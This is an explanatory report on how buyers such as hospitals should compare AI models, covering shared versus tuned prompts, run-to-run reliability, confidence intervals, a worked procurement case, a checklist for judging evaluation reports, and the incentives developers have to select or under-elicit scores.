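Unlike a safety tester, a hospital choosing a model is usually more worried about a score that is too high than one that is too low. If the model does worse than its score suggested, staff will act on wrong answers or spend hours correcting them. The hospital therefore needs a figure that real performance is unlikely to fall below. It also has to decide which scores to compare, because the model that does best with a shared prompt may not be the one that does best when each model has its own prompt.

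### The same prompt or the best prompt

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. *Wazobia Eval* (2026), a test of how well models understand Nigerian Pidgin, does this so that scores reflect understanding rather than an advantage in prompting. A shared prompt also takes little effort to set up and is easy to check, but it may suit some models better than others. Claude models, for example, tend to respond better to prompts whose parts are marked with XML tags.

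Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that a company should tune the prompt for each candidate before choosing, since companies commonly tune prompts for their applications anyway. Let S(M, P) be the score of model M with prompt P. A benchmark with one shared prompt P₀ picks the model with the highest

S(M, P₀)

but the company wants the model with the highest

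S(M, P_M)

where P_M is the prompt tuned for model M.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how much tuning the instructions changed the models' ranking. Tau is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. The average was 0.23, which means that about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order and four swapped. On GSM8K, a closed commercial model led when all the models shared the original prompt, but an open model with 8 billion parameters led after tuning. A company that relied on the shared prompt would have passed over the smaller model.

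The effect varied by task. Tau was 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant, which the models already did well, and −0.40 for answering questions as a product consultant. Sadjoli and colleagues ran the tuning only once per model, so chance may explain some of the swaps between models with close scores. They also left out reasoning models, which often gain less from tuning. Still, better prompts also changed some of the rankings in the HELM comparison.

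Comparing models on a shared prompt is fairer if nobody will adapt the prompt after the purchase, but tuned scores matter more if a team will spend weeks on it. An evaluator who can run both tests should report both scores, as Grynets and colleagues plan to do in their testing system, which records each model's gain over a baseline prompt.

### What official guidance recommends

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science requires the same grading for every model. It lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its ability.

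The network also asks evaluators to use prompts, conversations and tasks as close to real use as is practical. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so a buyer with a basic score and a tuned score still has to work out which one applies.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 rests on similar principles, including comparability, realistic conditions and cost control (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The draft also calls for confidence intervals and for claims limited to what the test covered. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective when people are part of the process, as they are when an organization buys a chat product for its staff.

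The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's published notices still included no final version. NIST didn't plan to publish the comments it received, so the known objections come from organisations that released their own. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks for more attention to readers without technical training, because insurers and certification bodies increasingly rely on test results.

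Two later NIST drafts cover some of what AI 800-2 leaves out. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) deals with measuring uplift driven by "super intelligence" (SI). It was released on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

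### Accuracy and reliability

The most detailed published objection, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), argues that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats repeated runs mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty. It calls for evaluators to measure reliability as well, which it divides into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

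Suppose two agents each score 70%. One fails the same 30% of tasks every time, and the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. In five runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks. The second does so on only

0.7⁵ = 17%

A hospital could send the first agent's difficult tasks to staff, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, because nobody knows in advance which tasks that agent will fail. A single run gives both agents the same score, so the Princeton researchers run each task five times.

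Researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, newer models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. The results give a buyer good reason to test reliability separately from accuracy, but don't establish how reliable current models are.

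Princeton researchers also recommend that reports distinguish between agents that help a person and agents that replace one. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help but too unreliable to work alone. If it handles 200 requests a day, it will get about 20 wrong. A person who checks each reply can catch many of those errors, but an agent working alone passes them all on.

### Matching the score to the use

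If a product's developer writes the prompt and users only fill in a form, the tuned score is the best guide. It has to come from held-out tasks, run with the product's exact prompt, tools and computing budget. Further tuning after the test makes the score out of date.

For an open chat product, the buyer needs results from a user trial, because neither the basic score nor the tuned score accounts for the user gap. If no trial exists, the basic score is usually less misleading than the tuned score.

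Where consistency matters, such as when many wards send differently worded requests to one automatic system, the buyer should check how much each model's score varies across prompts. *CreditAudit* (2026) describes how to measure this by running each model on the same questions with different routine instructions, such as "be concise" or "be cautious and verify". Because the questions stay the same, changes in the score come mainly from the instructions. The buyer can then compare models on this variation as well as on their average scores.

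In *The Wording Effect* (2026), the range in accuracy across valid phrasings of the same problems averaged 74.7 points over eight models and three benchmarks. Rephrasing also lost more correct answers than it gained. The 74.7-point range describes the extremes, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary rewording would lower accuracy. A more useful figure for most buyers is the 5th percentile of scores over prompts that resemble their own users' requests.

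### A procurement case

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about its drug guidelines. It puts equal effort into tuning a prompt for each of two models, then tests both on 400 held-out questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 70% | 78% |
| Tuned prompt | 84% | 81% |
| Elicitation gap | 14 points | 3 points |

The first plan is an expert-built tool. A nurse selects a drug and a type of question from a form, and the hospital's software puts them into the tuned prompt. Model A is the better choice because it leads by 3 points under these conditions, but the lead is uncertain. If the two models get different results on 15% of the questions, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points. Detecting a 3-point lead reliably would take about 1,300 questions.

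The hospital may care more about meeting a minimum standard than about finding the best model. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that accuracy on such questions is at least 80%. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from each tuned score gives a lower limit of 81.0% for Model A and 77.8% for Model B. Only Model A meets the standard, even though the test hasn't shown that it is better than Model B.

The choice also depends on how much of the tuning gain survives in daily use. Forms change, and an edited prompt may lose part of its benefit. If a share s of each model's gain remains, Model A does better when

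70 + 14s > 78 + 3s

so s must be above 8/11, or about 73%. If only half of the gain survives, Model A scores 77% and Model B 79.5%. The hospital should choose Model A only if it can keep its prompt under control and retest it after every change.

The second plan is an open chat window where staff type whatever they like. Without a trial, Model B is the better choice, since it leads by 8 points with the basic prompt. Chance is unlikely to explain that lead, because the interval is about 4 to 12 points even if the models get different results on 20% of the questions.

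A third plan is an automatic system that answers written requests from every ward. The hospital collects 50 plain prompts from nurses and scores both models with each. Model A's scores run from 52% at the 5th percentile to 79% at the 95th, and Model B's run from 74% to 80%. Model B is the safer choice because even its 5th-percentile score is above Model A's median of 70%. A model with a large elicitation gap isn't necessarily this sensitive to plain wordings, so the hospital has to measure the spread separately.

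A user trial could change the choice of model for the chat window. Suppose staff score 68% with Model A, 63% with Model B and 65% with the printed guidelines alone. Suppose the conversations also show that Model A asks for the patient's weight when a nurse leaves it out, while Model B gives a standard dose without asking. Model A would then be the better choice despite its lower basic score. The trial would also suggest that buying Model B could be worse than buying nothing. In the earlier medical trial, people with a model likewise did no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

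A trial would need about 1,500 answers in each group to reliably detect the 5-point difference between the two models, and more if each nurse answers many questions. It would need over 4,000 in each group to detect Model A's 3-point advantage over the printed guidelines. If the hospital can't run a trial that large, it can run a limited pilot in which pharmacists check the answers, and expand it only if the results are good.

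Testing should continue after the purchase, because the provider may update the model and staff may start to use it differently. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that government agencies should evaluate AI systems continuously, and that existing law gives them the authority to require it. US federal buyers may also have help during procurement, since NIST has agreed to support the General Services Administration with AI evaluation at that stage.

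### A checklist for judging a report

A reader should compare the claim with the test before checking the details. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims about the system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a vendor that claims its model "answers clinical questions correctly 84% of the time" may have tested it only on multiple-choice questions with one prompt.

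The table below lists what a report on prompted scores should include. Each missing item suggests a particular problem but doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

| Item | What to suspect if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact basic and tuned prompts | The basic prompt was unusually weak, or the tuned one contains examples close to the test questions |
| Tuning effort for each model | One model got weeks of work and its rivals got a standard prompt |
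| Held-out tasks | The evaluator chose the prompt by its score on the same tasks, so the score will probably fall on new ones |
| Reasoning setting and computing budget | The score needs more time or money per answer than the buyer will spend |
| Number of runs, with an interval | The lead is due to chance, or the report gives the best of several runs |
| Safeguards on or off | The product will refuse requests that the tested model answered. In a safety test, refusals may have hidden an ability |
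| Who did the tuning | The person who tuned the prompts had a reason to want a high or low score |
| Model version and provider | The buyer will get a different version, or one that runs with a shorter memory for text or reduced precision |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. It recommends a small trial run to check whether the results roughly match published ones. A buyer can do this with a few dozen public questions before paying for a larger test.

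A lack of held-out tasks is often the easiest omission for a buyer to fix, because the buyer can write 200 new questions and run the vendor's prompt on them. Missing information about tuning effort is much harder to make up for, because the buyer would have to tune the rival models itself.

Most published results would fail this checklist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers' reports included none of these settings, while the outside groups' reports included 16.6% of them. Automatic collection may have missed some details that appear elsewhere, but that probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

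The same researchers are sceptical of checklists that evaluators have to fill in. These checklists take effort, repeat work already done for other documents, and have not been widely adopted. This is a good reason to collect settings automatically from test software. This argument applies less to a buyer, who can require the missing information in the contract.

### Incentives

The procurement case shows how much an interested party could gain by choosing which scores to compare. Model A's developer could advertise its tuned score of 84% against Model B's basic score of 78%, a lead of 6 points. Model B's developer could advertise its tuned score of 81% against Model A's basic score of 70%, a lead of 11 points. Every number would be correct. When both models are tested with the same kind of prompt, Model A leads by 3 points with tuned prompts, and Model B leads by 8 with basic ones.

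A developer can do this unintentionally. Its engineers know their own model well, read its failures every day and may have written the test software around it. They may believe that a rival's standard prompt is fair. Developers also work towards well-known tests. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes how they "teach to the test" with similar data, which makes models hard to compare even when no test question has leaked.

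In a dangerous-capability test, the developer has the opposite incentive. A high score can lead to expensive safeguards or delay a release, so the developer benefits if tuning stops early. If the danger threshold were 80%, Model A would be below it with the basic prompt and above it with the tuned one. Under-elicitation can also be accidental, as it may have been when Anthropic left basic techniques out of some evaluations. Readers can't tell from the score whether it was deliberate, but they can check whether the developer put as much work into its safety tests as into the results it advertises.

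Outside checks of scores are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in prompts and settings could explain many of these disagreements, so the disagreements aren't evidence that anyone cheated.

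An outside evaluator has less reason to favour a particular result but may be unable to elicit the model's full capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside teams often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe if the outside team had only three days and could not switch off the safeguards.

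A buyer can use the commercial incentive to get a fairer comparison. The hospital could give both vendors the same practice questions and the same limit on hours and model calls, let each tune a prompt for its own model, and score both prompts on questions that neither vendor has seen. Each vendor would then have good reason to find the best prompt for its model, and couldn't skew the comparison by neglecting its rival's prompt. A safety test could create a similar incentive by paying an outside team more for every verified improvement it makes on the developer's score.
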